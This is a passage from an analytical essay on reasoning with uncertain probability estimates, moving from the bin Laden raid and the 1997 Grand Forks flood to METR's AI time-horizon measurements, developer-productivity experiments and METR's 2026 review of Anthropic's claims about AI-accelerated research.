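Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest two reasons why the president's estimate ended up lower. People often say "50/50" when a question is complicated, and they adjust probabilities out of caution. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider the second habit a mistake, because caution should affect the decision and not the probability. If officials lower the chance of finding bin Laden and raise the chance of a terrorist attack out of caution, nobody can tell what they believe.

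Averaging is right only if the advisers have all seen the same evidence, as Morell said they had. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but if the two pieces of evidence are independent, combining them with Bayes' theorem gives 84%. A release committee should therefore ask whether two evaluation teams disagree about the same test results or have seen different evidence.

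*The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that the president made a mistake. It argues that he never meant a probability of 0.5 and was telling his advisers that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. That is plausible, but he still had to weigh the chance of success against the consequences of failure, and a 40% chance and an 80% chance could lead to different choices. A better defence of a figure below 69% is that intelligence analysts might be overconfident as a group. Morell was cautious partly because he remembered the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003.

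The figure probably did not change the decision. At 50%, the raid was worth ordering if missing a real opportunity was at least as bad as raiding the wrong house. At 69%, it was worth ordering even if raiding the wrong house was twice as bad as missing one. The president ordered it at 50%, so he would presumably have ordered it at 69% too. If he had refused, he might have lost the opportunity because of the low figure.

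Friedman and Zeckhauser also think that advisers should have told the president how much their estimate might change if he waited, which they call responsiveness. Suppose the estimate is a 70% chance that bin Laden is there. In one situation, a month's work might move it to 60% or 80%. In another, there is a 15% chance of learning that he is definitely not there and a 35% chance of learning that he definitely is. Waiting is worth much more in the second situation, but a list of conflicting probabilities doesn't show which situation the president is in.

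### The Grand Forks flood

In February 1997 the US National Weather Service warned of record flooding on the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. Its outlook gave a crest of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if a normal amount did. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet. In April the river reached 54.35 feet. The *Executive Summary* of the agency's own inquiry put the damage in and around the two towns at $3.6 billion, though no deaths were directly due to the flood.

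Many people had treated the two figures as a minimum and a maximum. In fact the higher one was roughly a median, with about an even chance that the river would exceed it. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* lists earlier outlooks for East Grand Forks, with the crests that followed:

| Year | Outlook with normal rain and snow (feet) | Actual crest (feet) | Difference (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
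| 1980 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| 1982 | 42.0 | 37.1 | −4.9 |
| 1984 | 36.0 | 38.2 | +2.2 |
| 1985 | 35.0 | 25.8 | −9.2 |
| 1986 | 39.0 | 37.9 | −1.1 |
| 1987 | 34.0 | 33.1 | −0.9 |
| 1989 | 40.0 | 44.3 | +4.3 |
| 1993 | 37.5 | 35.6 | −1.9 |
| 1994 | 42.0 | 33.0 | −9.0 |
| 1995 | 37.0 | 37.8 | +0.8 |
| 1996 | 44.5 | 45.8 | +1.3 |
| 1997 | 49.0 | 54.3 | +5.3 |

Anyone with the first eleven rows could have put a rough range around 49 feet, using the typical error of 4.5 feet. The levees failed at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet. A bell curve centred on 49 feet with that typical error gives a 28% chance that the river would pass 51.6 feet. Only one crest in eleven had exceeded its outlook by that much, which suggests a lower chance. Either way, the risk was large enough to justify expensive precautions. The February outlook had helped the Army Corps of Engineers get $8 million for early flood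 work, and the flood caused more than 400 times that amount in damage.

The towns' mistake was understandable. The Weather Service published no scenario with above-average rain or snow, so 49 feet was the highest figure anyone saw. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another part of the inquiry, found that constant repetition had made users "lock in" on it. Some people also became complacent because the figure was only 0.2 feet above a flood the city had survived.

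The forecasters are harder to excuse than the towns because they had more information. On 3 April their model gave a crest well below 49 feet, but they were reluctant to lower the figure. A blizzard on 5 and 6 April brought one to three inches of precipitation. The forecasters dropped the words "with normal precipitation", because more than the normal amount had already fallen, but they repeated 49 feet every day until 13 April. The figure was defensible if the blizzard only brought their real estimate back up to 49 feet, as it may have done. But users expected the forecast to rise after the blizzard, and many took the unchanged figure as a sign of confidence.

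From 14 to 18 April the forecast crest rose in steps from 50 feet to 54. Crews kept adding "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to switch to protecting critical buildings and higher neighbourhoods. The Weather Service's stepwise increases were unintentional. Its predicted flow had not changed, but it converted that flow into a river height using a curve that stopped at the highest flow anyone had measured. Its software extended the curve automatically, a clear case of the model error discussed earlier. Once the river had exceeded several forecasts in a row, the forecasters should have suspected the curve and added several feet at once.

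The Corps had a different curve, from a study for an unbuilt levee project, but did not pass it on. It later explained that the curve was a draft and that, until the river passed its 1979 flow on 17 April, it had no reason to think the draft more accurate than the official curve. The Corps was entitled to trust the official curve more, but sharing both would have shown the forecasters how uncertain the conversion was. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction* (Morss and Wahl, 2007) uses the flood to examine who is responsible for explaining such uncertainty and who for using it.

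A published range would not have solved the problem for every user. Some told the inquiry that they wanted a range, others wanted a single best estimate, and some would have accepted a range only if it was narrow. Others said they would look only at the top number.

### The trouble with judging by outcomes

People know about Challenger and Grand Forks because they ended badly. Suppose officials resist 100 warnings, and disaster follows in the ten cases where the warning was right. If historians write about nine of the ten disasters but only two of the 90 false alarms, officials will have been wrong in 82% of the published cases but only 10% of all cases.

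The Grand Forks table includes cases that usually go unrecorded, in which anyone who dismissed the outlook turned out to be right. In 1985 and 1994 the river crested about nine feet below the outlook, a bigger miss than in 1997, and no one held an inquiry. In 1997 the same methods came within about two feet at most other places on the river.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. Vaughan found that hindsight had led the Challenger commission to select material and witnesses that put the blame on middle managers. Jones argues that the inquiries into Challenger and Columbia, the shuttle lost in 2003, made the causes look more obvious than they were and neglected the base rate of accidents. If every flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, an accident was likely eventually, whoever was in charge.

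Good outcomes mislead in the same way. Bin Laden's presence in the compound is only weak evidence that the team leader's 95% was a better estimate than the president's 50%, because it was less than twice as likely under the first estimate as under the second. Apollo's safe returns seemed to prove that NASA could do without risk analysis. If the shuttle's risk was 1 in 100, a manager who overruled a worried engineer would have seen the crew come home 99 times out of 100, even if the risk was unacceptable every time.

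A fairer test uses only what people could have known at the time. Ullian's count of rocket failures and the river outlooks up to 1996 were available then, but the later estimates of shuttle risk were not. An AI company that wants to know how often its reviewers wrongly reject warnings should record every warning they reject, with their reasons and probabilities, before anyone knows the outcome.

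## How do AI evaluators and experts handle uncertain estimates?

Very few experiments have included AI safety staff. One of the closest is the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), in which 111 AI experts rated how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk, read a randomly assigned article, and rated the statements again. Only about ten were safety researchers, or two or three per article, too few to show how safety researchers react. The articles contained arguments and stories, not competing estimates, so the survey couldn't test how anyone responds to a range of estimates.

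The answers people gave before reading are more informative. When asked on a five-point scale whether they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Two reviewers from these groups could reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same new estimate. One-line summaries of the survey could also mislead. Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

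### What reviewers receive

Wilson and colleagues found no published range in three quarters of the hiring-fairness results they examined, which left reviewers with no range to weigh. Part of the problem is that only one of the metrics in common use could express uncertainty as a probability.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, found similar gaps when they collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one setting needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result.

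When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Evaluators probably repeat the most popular tests most often, so this proportion may not hold for other tests. But a reviewer who has only one score cannot detect an error of that size. When developers and outsiders both reported a result, the developers provided none of the reproducibility details, while the outsiders provided 16.6% of them.

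### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are among the most quoted estimates in AI. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the model's chance of success p follows

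ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(h / t)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

A horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

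METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade, and the human completion times come from people new to the project. METR expects time horizons for other valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### When models outgrow the tasks

A horizon becomes very uncertain when the test contains few tasks that the model fails. Suppose b is 0.5 and the longest tasks all take people eight hours. If the model completes half of them, its horizon is 8 hours. The horizon rises to 18 hours if it completes 60% and to 44 hours if it completes 70%. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026, so a difference of ten percentage points is about three tasks.

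The first three rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Estimated horizon (hours) | Confidence interval (hours) | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 4.3 |
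| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 12.5 |

Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty interval for a while. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its interval was as wide as Opus 4.5's had been before METR added the tasks. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

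Long tasks take a lot of work to build. For example, timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR had human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others.

METR calculates its intervals as if those human times were exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the times widened the intervals by a modest 14%, assuming the errors are random. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

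The doubling time, which is how long horizons take to double across model generations, changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the trend. A reviewer can therefore trust METR's estimated growth rate more than any single horizon, but a threshold set in hours depends on a single horizon. The trend could still be wrong if METR's more skilled testers took the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

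METR's revision of its own estimates shows how a change of test can look like a change in AI progress. With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new figure lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR pointed out that the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks. The old and new sets shared 155 tasks, so their estimates should differ by less than that interval allows. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so it was now measuring a slightly different quantity. It published the old and new estimates side by side so readers could see how much each model's estimate had changed.

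Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

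METR has since built a harder test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that the best public models had reached 27 hours on this test and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The same update covered work that computers can't easily mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model could run a research project needs these results as well as the 27-hour figure.

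### How people quote the horizons

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the host asked a METR researcher what it means to say, for example, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of "4 hours and 50 minutes". The interval around that estimate at the time ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours. Saying "about 5 hours, but possibly 2 or 20" would have been just as easy and much less misleading.

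News reports simplified further. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of the tasks was doubling, which on Fithian's analysis can mean almost no extra difficulty or a good deal of it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people endlessly reposting the chart on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects a similar reading on its own page, explaining that even an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs.

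Critics can make the opposite mistake. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is strong evidence against using METR's chart to predict how much of a company's real work AI can do, but weak evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly. Real work is messier than those tasks, and METR had already found that models do worse on messy ones.

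### An evaluator changes a forecast

Cotra, who now works at METR, has given an unusually full account of revising an estimate. In January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. The following month METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra expected the longest horizon to be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

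The new measurement alone could not justify that change. Ten months of growth from 12 hours gives about 32 hours if horizons double every seven months, 60 hours if they double every 131 days, and 128 hours if they double every 89 days, the rate METR had found since 2024. The starting point was just as uncertain, since growth at the 131-day rate from the two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives about 26 hours and 330 hours.

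Cotra acknowledged this and did not take the 12 hours literally. She based her case for a large revision on other evidence. Of the 19 software tasks in the test that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Looking for separate evidence is the right response when a new estimate has a very wide range.

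The November result of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January forecast and far below the March one. But METR measured it on new, harder tasks, while Cotra was predicting performance on tasks like the old ones, so the result doesn't show that the revision was a mistake. Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming the test that will settle the question and saying what should happen if models become too capable for it to measure.

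Some forecasters revised even faster after METR estimated Anthropic's rate of progress in November. Within five days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Previously, the one with the shortest timeline had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### Asking experts for ranges

A test score doesn't measure how much harm a model could do, so some researchers ask experts to estimate it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI at different levels of benchmark performance would change one kind of cyberattack. The experts estimated the number of attackers, how often each would attack, the chance of success and the damage done, with a range around each figure. A facilitator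 then helped them discuss their disagreements, and they estimated again.

The experts' estimates varied much more for numbers of attackers, numbers of attacks and damage than for probabilities, which can't go above 100%. Multiplying the estimates together increases the uncertainty. If three independent estimates could each be 3 times too high or too low, their product could be nearly 7 times too high or too low, at the same level of confidence. The experts also disagreed more about the effect of AI that could do harder benchmark tasks, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable systems.

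Murray and colleagues found that the experts differed greatly in how confident they were about assessing their own uncertainty. This makes it risky to weight estimates by their precision, because a narrow range may reflect an expert's confidence rather than knowledge. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks a year with a standard deviation of 1, and another expects 30 with a standard deviation of 10. A precision-weighted average gives the second expert almost no weight, producing an estimate of 10.2 with a standard deviation of 1. Drawing equally from both distributions gives a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of about 12. Murray and colleagues also mixed the experts' distributions, which is safer until the experts have track records that show whose ranges are reliable.

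The researchers also used language models to simulate experts, which let them cover nine kinds of attack instead of one. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but often predicted smaller increases in the other factors. They also gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI. A company that replaced its experts with simulated ones could therefore get a lower and seemingly more certain estimate of risk without learning anything new about the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

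### What happened to "19% slower"

METR's developer experiment produced a famous headline figure and later estimates that disagreed with it. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, which barely excludes no effect.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results six months later in a post, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

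| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first two rows differ by 37 points, about 2.4 times their combined standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. This calculation is rough because the same ten people contributed to both results. But the tools changed between the two periods, so the results could both be right. A reviewer who took a precision-weighted average would conclude that AI makes developers about 5% slower, which isn't an accurate description of either period.

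METR (2026) warned readers against relying on the new figures. Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

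Omissions like that can hide most of an effect. Suppose a developer submits ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 6% of the total time. The developer leaves out an eleventh task that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. Across all eleven tasks, AI would reduce the total from 40 hours to about 21, a saving of 48%, but the experiment would measure 6%.

An outside reanalysis gives this explanation some support. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can partly predict where AI will help, it would probably have helped more than average on the tasks they hold back.

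METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. It treated this unreliable estimate soundly by changing its view of the direction, explaining which way the errors probably ran, and not offering a new headline figure. Its weakest evidence was what developers had said in conversation, because the first experiment had shown that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. METR acknowledged this too, and proposed alternatives such as shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving every developer the same fixed tasks.

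METR had withheld a headline figure, but other people supplied one. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrected posts announcing that METR had found an "18% productivity boost". That figure came from the ten returning developers, and the posts left out the much smaller effect among the 47 new ones. The original figure also kept circulating. In July 2026, five months after METR's update, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) reported the 19% slowdown as news, with a title that means "AI coding makes developers 19% less efficient". Both versions gave readers a single number with the wrong sign or the wrong date, and no range.

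Even a precise figure for time per task would not be enough to work out how much more software a company produces. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that AI tools raised coding productivity but output rose by less. With AI agents, reviewing the code took longer and more of it needed revision. A reviewer estimating how much AI speeds up a company's research should expect similar delays in the steps that AI doesn't speed up.

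### Proposals for better review

Evaluation cards are meant to give readers the context that a bare score lacks. Reuel and colleagues' version gathers published information about a model, a benchmark and each test run into one record. It flags missing settings, shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and warns when results from different sources aren't comparable. It has separate views for researchers and for readers such as policymakers.

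Reuel and colleagues based the design on 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Applying it to thousands of models showed that software can find the gaps automatically, but not that anyone makes better decisions after seeing a card. A card can't supply an interval that the evaluator never calculated, although it can make the omission obvious. Wilson and colleagues propose a similar AI Risk Report Card, which would show how severe a harm could be and how uncertain it is, and they call for experiments to test whether it works.

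Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, focus on the reviewer rather than the document. They worry that companies under time pressure, using AI to help write their safety reports, can produce convincing documents that nobody involved really understands. They propose that a decision-maker sign a statement claiming to understand four things well enough: the system and its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision, and why the decision has been framed that way. Tests would check whether the person can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise each of them. The statement would also list what the person doesn't understand and whether those gaps matter.

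Tests of this kind could reveal variance neglect before a release meeting. In the invented example, a chair could ask each reviewer what they would recommend if the headline figure's standard deviation were 10 points instead of 4. The second team's 32% estimate would then get more weight, raising the combined best estimate from 22.4% to 27.3% and the chance that the model is above the 30% threshold from 2% to 33%. Reviewers whose recommendation stays the same should be able to explain why.

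Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that they could apply it in both cases, and that looking for gaps in understanding led them to improve the safety argument itself. But only its designers applied the method. They wrote tests for decision-makers but did not try them on any, so it is still unknown whether a busy executive would take the tests, or whether people who pass make better decisions than people who fail.

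Evaluators could test all of these proposals with methods researchers have already used on officials. They could give real reviewers the same score with either a narrow or a wide range, show half of them an evaluation card, and compare how much each group changes its judgment with how much it should.

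## What happened when METR's range met Anthropic's headline figure in 2026?

In 2026 METR twice reviewed Anthropic's public statements about AI that automates research, and then made its own estimate of how much faster the company's models were improving. A factor of 2 mattered most, because Anthropic's current safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a capability threshold. Anthropic supplied much of the evidence and had some control over what METR could publish.

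### The February report and its survey

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was a "very low" risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on the survey of sixteen staff discussed at the start. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey was too weak to support Anthropic's conclusion.

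The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer was "<50% chance". Respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would both have chosen it. If all sixteen respondents had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "no". METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

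The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that it would use the survey to help rule a higher capability level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this might anchor staff towards underrating the model. It also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, since developers in its 2025 experiment had misjudged it badly.

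Anthropic had reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five people it followed up with never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The person had at first given a higher answer than most colleagues, and so was one of the likeliest to disagree. That matters more than the change in the total, since fifteen negative answers out of fifteen are almost as informative as sixteen out of sixteen.

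METR criticised the miscount in the original version of its review, then dropped the criticism from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. METR did not ask Anthropic to change the "very low" verdict in either version. It agreed with the verdict, mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

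That was a sound response, because a weak argument for a claim doesn't make the claim false. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though, which gave METR a reason to soften its criticisms but not to invent any. METR's criticisms are therefore more convincing than its agreement.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation. For example, it might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction. By August, the main question was how large this speed-up had become.

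### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August, with an updated threshold for AI that automates AI research. This is the "observe or expect" rule described earlier, under which a doubling counts if it is plausibly due to automation. Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the doubling is relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

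Anthropic was open about some of its uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also reports that Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. However, the company sounded definite when it said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

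The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

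Suppose Anthropic's best estimate was 1.97 and it saw a 60% chance that the true figure was lower. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would then be a little under 40%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would fairly describe that best estimate, but few readers would guess that the company saw a nearly 40% chance of being wrong. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have told readers more, and METR is clearly right.

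Anthropic has a partial defence, because a company that reports against a threshold has to say which side it thinks it is on, and its best estimate was on the lower side. But the sentence it left out of the public version contains no technical detail, so it is hard to see how publishing it could have helped a competitor. "Not yet" also covers only half of the policy's test, because a company can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling before it observes one. An estimate of almost 2 therefore makes it important to know what the company expected next.

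METR could accept Anthropic's verdict that the July models posed "low" risk and still think the models might have crossed the threshold, because the threshold is an early warning, meant to be reached while the risk is still low.

### METR's November estimate

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, the same day as its review of the August report. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, but did not ask to try the company's unreleased models.

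Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The "acceleration" is the score's rate of increase since October 2025 divided by its earlier rate. On the recent trend, the score rises by about 29 points a year, so an acceleration of 1.9 implies that it previously rose by about 15 a year.

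| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the 1.9 an overestimate. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the 1.4 a poor measure of Anthropic's own progress.

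### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Brinsa explains that it doesn't cover the choice of which models to include. It also depends on one assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and changing that assumption produces the estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so a reader has little reason to ignore the low estimates.

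The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. The policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 10% higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes 1.7 by the policy's definition.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives a different account of what happened after October 2025. dprkay, a reader who redrew METR's chart in several ways, worried that its trend lines framed the data too strongly. The data also fitted quite well if Anthropic's scores jumped once, when it introduced its Mythos models, and then rose at 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay accepted that METR had ruled out a jump with no later acceleration. But a single jump raises total progress since 2025 without raising the current pace, so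 on this account the company's pace in October was well short of double the earlier rate.

Benchmarks also measure only part of research. They are most reliable for tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Anthropic's models were close to the top of many of these benchmarks. But research also involves deciding what to try next, which can be unclear even when an experiment has a clear answer.

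### How likely was a doubling?

METR's interval implies a probability of roughly 40% that the acceleration exceeded 2, if the upper side is treated as lognormal. That assumption is reasonable because the upper end is further from 1.9 than the lower end is. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1.9 to the upper end, 2.8, is ln(2.8/1.9), or 0.39. In a 95% interval this is 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.20. The distance from 1.9 to 2 is 0.05 on the same scale, or 0.26 standard deviations, and about 40% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

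This figure comes from reading a confidence interval as a credible interval, and it doesn't account for anything the interval leaves out. If the 1.4 had the same relative uncertainty, the chance of exceeding 2 would be only 4%. A reviewer who gave one third of the weight to the 1.4 version and two thirds to the main analysis would get 28%. METR's overall judgement was higher, at about 2, which suggests a roughly even chance of exceeding 2, and it rested partly on evidence that outsiders can't see.

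A reviewer can decide whether to take precautions without choosing among 28%, 40% and 50%. Under the cost rule described earlier, all three justify a precaution if a missed danger is at least three times as bad as a needless precaution. None of them justifies stating as fact that Anthropic had or hadn't doubled its pace.

The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current increase, with other factors probably important in late 2025. METR was confident only that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the earlier rate. The word "plausibly" in the policy makes it hard to defend a strict reading, which might require AI to account for the whole doubling.

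METR's 1.9 was also slightly lower than the 1.97 it had calculated from the private August report. The two figures use different indicators and cover different periods, but both rely on Anthropic's data, so neither independently confirms the other. Still, they show that the conflict was mostly between Anthropic's public wording and its private estimate, so METR's new number would have surprised readers of the public report much more than readers of the private one.

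### How far can outsiders trust METR's judgement?

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since details of how to improve models faster are valuable to competitors. Withholding them also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't check whether each redaction was necessary.

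METR wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so it may not make a stronger case than the published evidence. Readers who can't examine it have reason to widen their range, but no clear reason to move the centre up or down.

METR's interests could bias its judgement in either direction. It needs companies to keep giving it access, and acknowledged that criticising redactions might reduce that access. But finding that AI progress has doubled draws attention to its work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power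 between safety and capabilities.

These disclosures help readers judge METR's honesty, but they don't replace the missing data. METR itself thought the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

### Anthropic's filings and McCandlish's comments

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra noted. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

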